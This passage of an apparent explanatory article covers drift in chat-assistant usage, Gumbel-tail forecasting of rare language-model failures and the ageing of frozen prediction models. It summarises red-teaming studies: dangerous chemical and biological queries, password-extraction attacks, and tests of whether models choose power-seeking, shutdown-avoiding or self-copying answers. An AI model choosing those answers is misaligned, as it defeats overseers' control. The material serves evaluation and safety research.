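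The share of use devoted to coding varies widely between products. Coding made up 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample, whereas computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. These tasks are also moving out of chat. Between August 2025 and February 2026, their share fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent on Anthropic's API, which other software uses to call the model. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025 and found that programming ranked much higher at the start of the period than at the end.

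The trend in delegating whole tasks differs between products. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite an early analysis of Claude, from the winter of 2024–25, in which people guided the model in 57 percent of conversations and handed the task over in 43 percent. By February 2026, guided use had risen slightly on Claude.ai. On ChatGPT, requests to produce something fell from about 46 to 35 percent of messages in a year, while questions and chat grew. Delegation increased elsewhere. In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Using a single prompt gives a person fewer chances to catch a mistake halfway, so the same task may well have a different failure rate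 in each product.

### New users or new habits

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and separately followed some 12,000 users. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 percent of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2 percent in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. Individual users hardly changed how they used the assistant, and most of the drift came from newcomers with different habits.

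Chatterji and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT. They find that its move towards personal use happened mainly within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a group's average can change while every remaining member keeps the same habits, for example if those who use ChatGPT for work stop using it. The studies also cover different products and years.

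Users' fixed habits are a good reason to expect positive autocorrelation in the task mix. If most of this week's users return next week with similar requests, the mix can only change as fast as people join, leave or change how much they use the assistant.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides a more direct test. It divides English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, into twelve periods between April 2023 and May 2024. The longer the gap between training and test prompts, the less alike they were. Under the independent-shift assumption, the length of the gap should make no difference. The test is imperfect because each training set pooled all the periods up to some date, so the longest gaps always involve training sets from few periods. These sets would match a new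 period less well even if the order of periods were random.

Models trained on older data did modestly worse. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on older prompts and compared them with versions trained on data up to the test period. With another language model as judge, the older versions lost 44 percent of comparisons and won 37 percent. When the researchers trained models on one group of users and tested them on another, the models lost 87 percent. Differences between the prompts alone cannot easily explain this result, since by the main measure of similarity, prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods. WildChat is also an unusual sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that many of its conversations look like automated requests.

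### Cycles and jumps

Earlier editions of Anthropic's index each used a single week of data. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and found strong daily and weekly cycles. Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that programming ranked above games on Copilot on weekdays and below them at weekends, but they published only ranks, and shares are needed for the task-mix formula.

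Tasks also vary with the school year, which is a slower cycle. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to winter holidays. On Copilot, science and language learning ranked lower in the summer of 2025. Someone who saw only Anthropic's two samples might easily have mistaken the seasonal part of the fall for a lasting decline in students' use of Claude.

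Usage can also jump suddenly. When OpenAI released new image-generation features in the spring of 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose sharply in April, then fell partway back but stayed well above its old level. A spike in tax questions on Claude was much shorter. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by 16 April they had dropped sharply. Testers could have prepared for the tax questions because the deadline was known in advance, but they could not have foreseen the image launch from past usage data.

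### What a short series can show

Trends, cycles and jumps all produce positive lag-one autocorrelation. The table gives its value for idealised versions of each, with no noise at all.

| Pattern | Record | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 13 months in a straight line | 0.77 |
| Lasting jump | 9 months at one level, then 4 at another | 0.72 |
| Weekly cycle | 5 weekdays at one level and 2 weekend days at another, for many weeks | 0.30 |
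| Brief spike | 2 high days in 60 | 0.48 |

A year of monthly figures can't distinguish the trend from the jump in this way, although the two call for quite different forecasts. Thirteen independent months would rarely give a value above about 0.5, so 0.77 is good evidence against the independent-shift assumption. But it doesn't show which part of that assumption is wrong, the fixed distribution or the independence. A high value can come from a trend with independent noise, or from a task mix that wanders persistently around a fixed average.

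Sample autocorrelation also depends on the number of points. For a straight line of $n$ points it is exactly $1 - 3/n$, which is 0.875 for two years of monthly figures and zero for three points. Figures from three successive editions of a report could therefore have a perfectly linear trend and no autocorrelation.

Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data cover 183 days, long enough for a rough estimate of the autocorrelation in the daily share of factual lookups. Suppose that share fell linearly at the average rate they measured, about 0.08 percentage points a day. With just under 1,000 conversations a day, sampling error alone would give the daily share a standard deviation of about 1.6 points around that line. The expected lag-one autocorrelation would then be about 0.85, all of it from the trend. To learn whether bad days also cluster apart from the trend, an analyst would need to subtract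 the trend from the daily figures and study what remains.

Chatterji and colleagues plot their shares as averages over the previous 28 days, which makes it even harder to estimate autocorrelation from their charts. Neighbouring points share 27 of their 28 days, so they would have an autocorrelation of 0.96 even if the daily values were independent. The averaging also removes the weekly cycle and turns an overnight jump into a four-week climb. To avoid the overlap, an estimate should use points at least 28 days apart, which leaves about a dozen.

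Changes in method can also look like drift. Anthropic's figures for personal use are 35 percent in November 2025, 42 percent in February 2026 and, assuming equal traffic every day, about 39 percent in the spring. The small fall after February may be due to changes in method, because the spring figure also includes conversations in Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks, and comes from continuous sampling instead of a single week.

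### Whether the drift raised the risk of failure

Copilot's drift towards harder tasks may have reduced the share of conversations that left the user's task incomplete. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model judge whether each conversation completed the user's task. Among less active WildChat users, it marked as incomplete 38 percent of requests to find a website, 14 percent of both factual lookups and research questions, and 6 percent of text-generation tasks. If Copilot's users had the same rates, and the five other kinds of task kept their relative proportions, the change in task mix would have lowered the overall share of incomplete conversations by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points in six months. The fall in website requests, from 5.3 to 1.7 percent of conversations, contributes most to this reduction.

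This estimate is unreliable because two people who labelled a sample for completion agreed on only 62 percent of it, and many of the "incomplete" conversations contained only a greeting such as "Hi" rather than a real task.

Failure rates also depend on the user. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and about 3 points higher on the same tasks, as judged by Claude. If the share of conversations from newer users rose by 20 points, overall success would fall by about one point. More than half of that fall would occur even if every task's share stayed the same, and the formula would not account for this part because it gives each task one failure rate for all users. The longer-term users may simply differ from newer ones, since people who had little success may have stopped using Claude.

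Even when a company publishes success rates, they are too broad to estimate how often severe failures occur. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January edition, gives a success rate of 66 percent for tasks that need a college education. The other 34 percent must include many answers that were unhelpful but not severe failures.

Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to rate ChatGPT exchanges as good or bad, based on signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. Images and other media had 1.7 good exchanges for every bad one, and technical help had 2.7, the two lowest ratios of any topic. This means about 37 percent of the rated exchanges were bad for media and 27 percent for technical help. If users reacted equally often in every topic, the five-point rise in media requests would add about 1.9 points to the overall share of bad exchanges, and the seven-point fall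 in technical help would remove about as much.

The two effects cancel over the year but may not cancel within it. Much of the harmful change came in a jump after the image launch, and Chatterji and colleagues mention no comparable jump in technical help. This looks like drift with positive skew, but the evidence comes from only one launch. If eleven monthly changes are zero and the twelfth is an increase, their skewness is 3.0 whether the increase is one point or twenty. OpenAI now publishes monthly usage figures that begin in July 2024, but they would have to cover many more launches to show whether such jumps usually occur in the riskier tasks.

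## Forecasting a language model's rarest failures from a small sample

A failure that occurs once in a million requests barely affects a published success rate, and a test of a thousand requests will probably miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of such failures before release, even if the model never fails during testing. The method measures how close each test request comes to causing a failure, then extrapolates from the requests that come closest.

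The method assumes that later requests are independent draws from the same distribution as the test requests. Drift can therefore make the forecast inaccurate, either because later requests are riskier or because risky requests cluster in time.

### From a query to a score

Jones and colleagues call a request a query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query can produce 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single output shows the unwanted behaviour:

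$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{output shows the behaviour} \mid \text{query } x).$$

A test that takes one output per query would usually count this query as safe, but its elicitation probability of 0.001 means that the model would produce the behaviour about once in 1,000 outputs. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many outputs. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can instead calculate the probability from those that the model assigns to each successive word, which takes much less compute.

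Elicitation probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.000045 has a score of −2.3, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. Riskier queries always score higher. Every possible score also corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the scores can't produce an impossible probability.

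### Fitting and extending the line

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the upper tail of the scores then falls off exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, this makes the tail a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a<0.$$

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, estimate $S$ at each from its rank, and fit the line by least squares. To forecast the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

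$$Q_\psi(n) = \sigma(\log n + b), \qquad \sigma = -1/a.$$

The number $\sigma$ is the scale of the tail. Each tenfold increase in queries raises the forecast by about $2.3\sigma$. Equivalently, $-\log p$ for the riskiest query shrinks as a power law, in proportion to $n^{-\sigma}$.

For illustration, let $\sigma = 0.2$ and let the one-in-100 query have $-\log p = 10$.

| One query in | $-\log p$ | Elicitation probability |
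|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 20% |

A developer with 1,000 test queries can observe only the top two rows, where even the riskiest query fails about once in 550 attempts. The other rows assume that the line stays straight. Extreme value theory allows two tail shapes besides the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel shape by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training, so the main support for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

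### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ deployment queries. It approximates the success rate of the most effective attack on the model in deployment, and it can be forecast directly from the line.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. In the example above, the line reaches one half at about one query in 62 million.

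The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query elicits the failure, can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, it is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk by simulation, drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results and, for the rarest queries, from the extended line.

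### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. Jones and colleagues divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

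Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and measured how likely it was to choose the misaligned answer. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
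|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word of that sentence | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. For deployments of 10,000 queries, raising the test size from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders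 of magnitude.

Exact sentences are an artificial target, since a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

In every experiment, the test and deployment queries came from the same generated pool, and their order carried no information. The experiments therefore tested extrapolation to more queries but not to later ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. They say a beta test can partly close the gap between test and real queries but does not handle shifts over time. They suggest refitting the line during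 deployment to make forecasts less sensitive to drift.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. The method steers a model towards harmful outputs, so that they appear more often in a sample, and then corrects the estimate for the steering. It measures the risk of a given query but does not predict which queries people will send.

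### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the forecast's errors come from. If $\hat Q$ is the forecast and $Y$ the highest score in deployment, then

$$\hat Q - Y = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

The rank term $T$ comes from estimating a tail from a few scores, and it is mostly noise with some bias. The highest test score is, on average, rarer than its rank suggests, so the fitted line tends to predict scores that are too high. With ten fitted scores, a perfectly straight tail, and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one.

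The curvature term $C$ depends on the shape of the tail. The line is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than an exponential tail implies, and too high if they become rare more quickly.

The occupancy term $G$ arises when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test missed by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including even one of these, but ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of drawing the line can fix this.

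Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual maximum probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size.

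But the direction of the error can change with the size of the test. For a closely related score, with deployments always ten times as large as the test, the average error was −2.5 scale units with 1,000 test prompts, +0.35 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. (A scale unit is the tail's local slope, which equals $\sigma$ on a straight tail.) Over-prediction may occur because real scores level off near a ceiling while the line continues upwards. So a developer can't rely on the method to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

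### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments to individual scores that would lower risk.

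Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a password game. They instructed Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, never to reveal a secret password, and sent it queries that tried to extract the password. The strongest attacks made up 0.32 percent of the queries, so a test set of 44 queries usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password secret lowered the worst risk about as much, but reduced the forecast error by a factor of less than 6.

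The advantage was less clear in a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. A simple correction to the forecasts after training raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

After the first attempts on real WildChat prompts, the models' replies to ordinary requests consisted mostly of asterisks. A version that limits how far the scores can move reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. With this version, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

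### The shift curve

In an appendix, Schwarzer and Niekum let the test and deployment queries come from different distributions. Let $q^{\mathrm f}(u)$ be the score that one test query in $e^u$ exceeds, and $q^{\mathrm d}(u)$ the equivalent for deployment. The shift curve is the gap between them:

$$\Delta(u) = q^{\mathrm f}(u) - q^{\mathrm d}(u).$$

A negative value means that deployment queries are riskier at that level of rarity. For a test of $M$ queries and a deployment of $N$, the average forecast error is approximately

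$$\Delta(\log N) + \tilde b\,\frac{dq^{\mathrm f}}{du}(\log M) - \gamma\,\frac{dq^{\mathrm d}}{du}(\log N),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.58$ and $\tilde b$ depends on the number of fitted scores and on $N/M$. With ten scores and $N/M = 100$, $\tilde b$ is about 2.10. If both tails are straight with the same scale $\sigma$, the last two terms add up to $1.52\sigma$. The forecast is then too low on average only if the shift curve is below $-1.52\sigma$ at the deployment's level of rarity.

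A shift too small to notice in typical queries can still raise the rarest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum construct two distributions that differ only in a share $2/N$ of queries, which score much higher in deployment. With $N$ at one million, their formula shows that two queries can raise the one-in-a-million score by five units while the average distance between the two distributions stays below 0.00004 units. A drift detector that compares ordinary queries would almost certainly miss this shift.

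It is more useful to know how much more common high-risk queries have become. If every high score is at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, a developer can allow for the shift by forecasting for $\rho N$ queries instead of $N$.

Schwarzer and Niekum used the password game again to test the effect of a shift, fitting the line only to the mildest family of prompts and using harsher ones in deployment. The squared error of the untrained model rose from 3.08 to 13.83, and forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training on the same kind of split reduced the error by a factor of about 59, almost as much as without the shift. But the training included samples of the harsher prompts, so this result does not show that the method can handle unforeseen drift.

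The appendix still assumes that all $N$ deployment scores are independent draws from one shifted distribution. This assumption can fit a lasting change in users just after the test, but not a task mix that keeps changing or dangerous queries that arrive in clusters.

### What dependence adds

The following calculation is in neither paper. It combines the Gumbel-tail forecast with the extremal index.

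Suppose that the overall distribution of scores is the same in the test and in deployment, but high scores arrive in clusters of five on average, so the extremal index $\theta$ is 0.2. For the maximum, $N$ queries then behave like $0.2N$ independent ones, and the right forecast is

$$Q_\psi(0.2N) = Q_\psi(N) - \sigma\log 5 \approx Q_\psi(N) - 1.6\sigma.$$

In the earlier example, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 100,000 queries, clustering lowers the worst elicitation probability from 8.1 to 3.1 percent. A forecast that ignores the clustering is therefore too high, and the bias of the rank term raises it further. If the test is 1,000 independent queries, the two effects together make the average forecast about $3.1\sigma$ too high.

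Clustering does not change the behaviour frequency, which is a long-run share. Its effect on aggregate risk depends on how likely each clustered query is to produce a failure. If a deployment produces one failure on average and failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. If failures arrive in independent groups of five on average, the chance falls to 18 percent, but deployments with any failures average 5.5. Clustering hardly matters for queries with low elicitation probabilities. For example, five consecutive queries that each fail 1 percent of the time have a 4.9 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

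A lasting shift towards riskier queries has the opposite effect. If high-risk queries become $\rho$ times as common and still arrive in clusters, the effective number of queries for the maximum is $\rho\theta N$. The last column applies this formula to the example of 100,000 queries.

| $\rho$ | $\theta$ | Effective queries | Change in highest score | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
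| 1 | 1 | $N$ | none | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | $0.2N$ | $-1.6\sigma$ | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | $N$ | none | 8.1% |
| 20 | 0.2 | $4N$ | $+1.4\sigma$ | 15% |
| 20 | 1 | $20N$ | $+3.0\sigma$ | 25% |

A twentyfold increase could happen if nearly all high-risk queries come from one kind of user whose share of traffic grows from 0.5 to 10 percent. The mix of tasks people give chat assistants has already drifted in one direction for months at a time, though nobody has published $\rho$ or $\theta$ for the most dangerous queries.

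A developer can't estimate either number from a test sample drawn from one calm period. Suppose that dangerous queries arrive only in bad weeks, which make up 5 percent of all weeks. If the developer draws 1,000 test queries at random from many years of traffic, about 50 will come from bad weeks. If all 1,000 come from one randomly chosen week, there is a 95 percent chance that none come from a bad week, in which case the line describes only good weeks. Even with the sample from many years, the developer can't estimate how long bad spells last without the date of each query and enough queries from neighbouring weeks to compare.

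### Harder questions and more severe errors

Elicitation probabilities measure how readily a failure occurs, but failures also differ in how much harm they do. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). Borrowing a formula from the study of earthquakes, Wang describes the number of errors at or above severity $m$ by

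$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm.$$

A smaller $b$ means that a larger share of errors is severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each answered 58.6 percent of questions incorrectly, but $b$ was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. By these estimates, each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

Using human-consensus scores, Wang found that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of $b$. Scores from language-model judges gave 31 such pairs. The count also depends on the severity at which the tail begins. In the judges' data, Wang's procedure fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 on all its errors but Ministral-14B only on those with a severity of at least 2.5. Starting every model's tail at 2.5 reduced the judges' count to 27, and starting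 it at 3 reduced the count to two. Error rates clearly leave out something about severity, but the comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B is less reliable than it looks.

Wang also tried to forecast severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The forecasts were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none, and only four came within a factor of 1.5. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions (0.92 and 0.96 on average), but harder questions raised the number of errors at every level of severity. This resembles the effect of $\rho$, in that errors throughout the tail become more common while the tail keeps its shape. If users gradually move to harder questions, a forecast from last year's easy ones could be too low even if it describes the shape of the tail correctly.

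### Repeated runs in separate batches

Repeating the same task can reveal shared variation if the repetitions are far enough apart. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses repeated runs to study whether AI agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. If a task has success probability $p$ and its runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability $p^2$. Runs launched together may share a faulty server, for example, which adds a covariance $c$:

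$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p^2 + c.$$

An analyst who assumes independence may mistake $c$ for a difference between tasks. Using pairs of runs from different batches avoids this error if the batches are independent.

Suppose an agent fails at a task 2 percent of the time on good days and 22 percent on bad days, with equal numbers of each. The chance that two runs both fail is 2.4 percent if they take place on the same day and 1.4 percent if they take place on independently chosen days. The difference of one percentage point is the variance of the daily failure rate. A thousand runs on one day would measure that day's rate precisely but would not show that the rate varies between days.

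Zhao compared same-batch and cross-batch pairs in two releases of data from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The estimated excess correlation within batches was −0.037 in one release and 0.008 in the other, and both intervals included zero. But in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5 to 13 percent of the time. The agent with good and bad days has an excess correlation of about 0.095, so a test like this would usually miss an elevenfold difference in its failure rate.

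Zhao counts runs as separate batches if more than an hour passes between them, and warns that cross-batch pairs can't show variation that batches share. This limitation is serious when conditions persist. For the retailer's chain, which has a weekly autocorrelation of 0.79, comparing same-week pairs with pairs one week apart would show only 21 percent of the shared variance, while comparing them with pairs ten weeks apart would show about 91 percent.

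## Loan default models and other frozen models as they age

People eventually learn whether a flight was late or a borrower defaulted, so researchers can check a frozen model's predictions for years after training. These checks can show whether performance declines steadily or collapses, and whether it recovers.

### An ageing test

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) define a model's age as the time since its last training. They gathered 32 datasets on flight delays at 15 US airports, the share prices of 11 companies, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities and the weather in Basel. They tested a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network on each dataset. All the models predicted quantities, such as the next day's temperature, rather than categories.

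Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they picked a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from $d$ days later. They then compared the mean squared error (MSE) with its value at the time of training:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(d) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0+d)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The conditions were favourable, because every model explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in its target when new, and no dataset had an abrupt change in the target.

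Some models stayed accurate for years, including one that predicted patients' waiting times, even though the hospital data drifted downwards. On the Basel weather data, the linear regression stayed accurate throughout, while the neural network did well for about a year before its error rose sharply. In other cases the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between the best and worst quarters of the results widened. The errors of several models followed a yearly cycle. A network trained on three months of weather had a stronger cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year.

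These results cannot show how long a period of high error lasts, because each simulation tests a separate model at a single age. Suppose error is more than triple its original level in a quarter of the tests at age two years. The chart would look the same whether every model has a bad week about once a month or a quarter of the models have permanently high error.

The test's starting point also makes ageing look worse. Vela and colleagues measured the original error right beside the training period, when conditions were most like those in the training data. Suppose that conditions follow the autoregressive process described earlier, with $\varphi = 0.8$ from week to week and variance $s^2$, and that a model fits the conditions of one particular week. The expected squared difference between those conditions and the conditions $k$ weeks later is

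$$2s^2(1-0.8^k),$$

which reaches 89 percent of its limit in ten weeks and then barely grows. The model's error would rise for a few months and level off, although conditions were only varying around a fixed average. Training on a whole year weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing should be addressed through the models rather than the data, because drift alone does not predict which models will fail. The weather example supports their claim about drift. But a frozen model would have the same expected error at every age if the joint distribution of inputs and answers never changed, and models differ in which changes they can tolerate.

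### What the 91 percent counts

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91 percent of their 128 combinations of model and dataset. The figure has since been repeated as a claim about AI in general, as in Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. But the 128 combinations are not a sample of models in use, and the paper does not state how much error must rise to count as degradation. The combinations are also not independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares, and one storm or market fall can affect many of them at once.

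In *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, Víquez Segura (2023) repeated a version of the test on weekly avocado sales and daily demand for New York taxis, this time with a stated threshold. A model qualified if its average error on test data was below 10 percent, and any later error above 15 percent counted as degradation. For boosted trees on the avocado data, 91.4 percent of the qualifying models crossed the threshold at least five times, but only 11.7 percent of predictions did. The first figure depends heavily on the length of the observation period, since almost any model will eventually cross the threshold five times.

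On the taxi data, the boosted trees' errors began to vary much more after about a year, while the linear model aged gradually. Only 170 of 1,500 linear models had qualified, so this compares a typical boosted model with an unusually lucky linear one.

It is still unclear whether complex models age faster than simple ones. Sime (2026) reports in *Machine learning model stability* that boosted trees and neural networks outperformed linear credit models throughout five years of outcomes, by a growing margin. Sime works for a consultancy that sells software for building such models.

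### Old models and hard years

An old model's errors may rise because the task has become harder for every model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a frozen fraud detector on four successive time windows. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4 to 9.5 percent higher than the frozen one but declined too, so age can explain only part of the fall. Fraud also became rarer, which lowers F1 even if a model separates fraud from honest payments as well as before.

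*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) deals with this problem in a study of models that predict suicide attempts from hospital records. It compares an old model with a new one trained on data from the test year, using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide than to one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The "aging effect" is the old model's shortfall as a share of the new model's AUC, so a year that is equally hard for both models does not increase it.

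### Nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum made a similar comparison using 1,347,681 loans that the US lender Lending Club issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20 percent of which ended in default. They trained boosted trees to predict default from ten facts known at the time of application, such as income, existing debts and credit score. The training data ended in 2009, and they tested the trees separately on each year from 2010 to 2018.

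They describe a model's reliability in year $t$ with two numbers. $A_t$ is the AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks loans by risk. $C_t$ is the calibration error. To compute it, they sort loans into 15 bins by predicted probability of default, take the gap between the average prediction and the actual default rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight. A model can rank loans well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts half the true probability for every loan.

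Volatility over $T$ years is the average yearly change in the pair:

$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(|A_t-A_{t-1}| + |C_t-C_{t-1}|\right).$$

If AUC falls from 0.64 to 0.62 and calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.03, that year contributes 0.03. Downside volatility counts only changes for the worse. Both are calculated after the event, whereas a bound based on a model's sensitivity to its inputs is derived in advance.

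Rahman and Tabassum compared four policies:

- The static model never changes.
- Yearly recalibration keeps the model's ranking but corrects its probabilities using the previous year's outcomes. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a staircase-shaped curve that never goes down.
- Yearly retraining builds a new model each year from the previous three years of loans.
- Triggered updating checks for drift and poor performance every year, then does nothing, recalibrates, retrains or does both.

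All the updates need known outcomes, whereas some image classifiers update themselves without labels.

The trigger uses a drift score,

$$D_t = 0.5\,\overline{\mathrm{KS}}_t + 0.5\,\overline{\mathrm{JSD}}_t,$$

which usually compares the current year with the previous three. The first term is the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numerical inputs, meaning the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. The second is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the shares of different categories have changed. The rule has two thresholds for this score, plus separate alarms for AUC and calibration error. The alarms matter because a drift score based on inputs would miss concept drift.

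| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility (95% interval) | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 (0.033–0.078) | 0.019 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 (0.036–0.118) | 0.024 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 (0.028–0.066) | 0.014 | 45 |
| Triggered updating | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 (0.026–0.069) | 0.017 | 12 |

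The static model's AUC was on average 8 percent lower than that of the model retrained every year. The static model's age may explain the gap, but so may the amount of training data, because Lending Club grew quickly after 2009 and the later retrained models had far more loans to learn from.

Retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 units, not 12. Charging 5 for the initial training would explain the difference, but the static model needed that training too and its cost is zero. Triggered updating was 73 percent cheaper than yearly retraining if it cost 12 units, and 84 percent cheaper if it cost 7.

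### Why yearly recalibration was less steady

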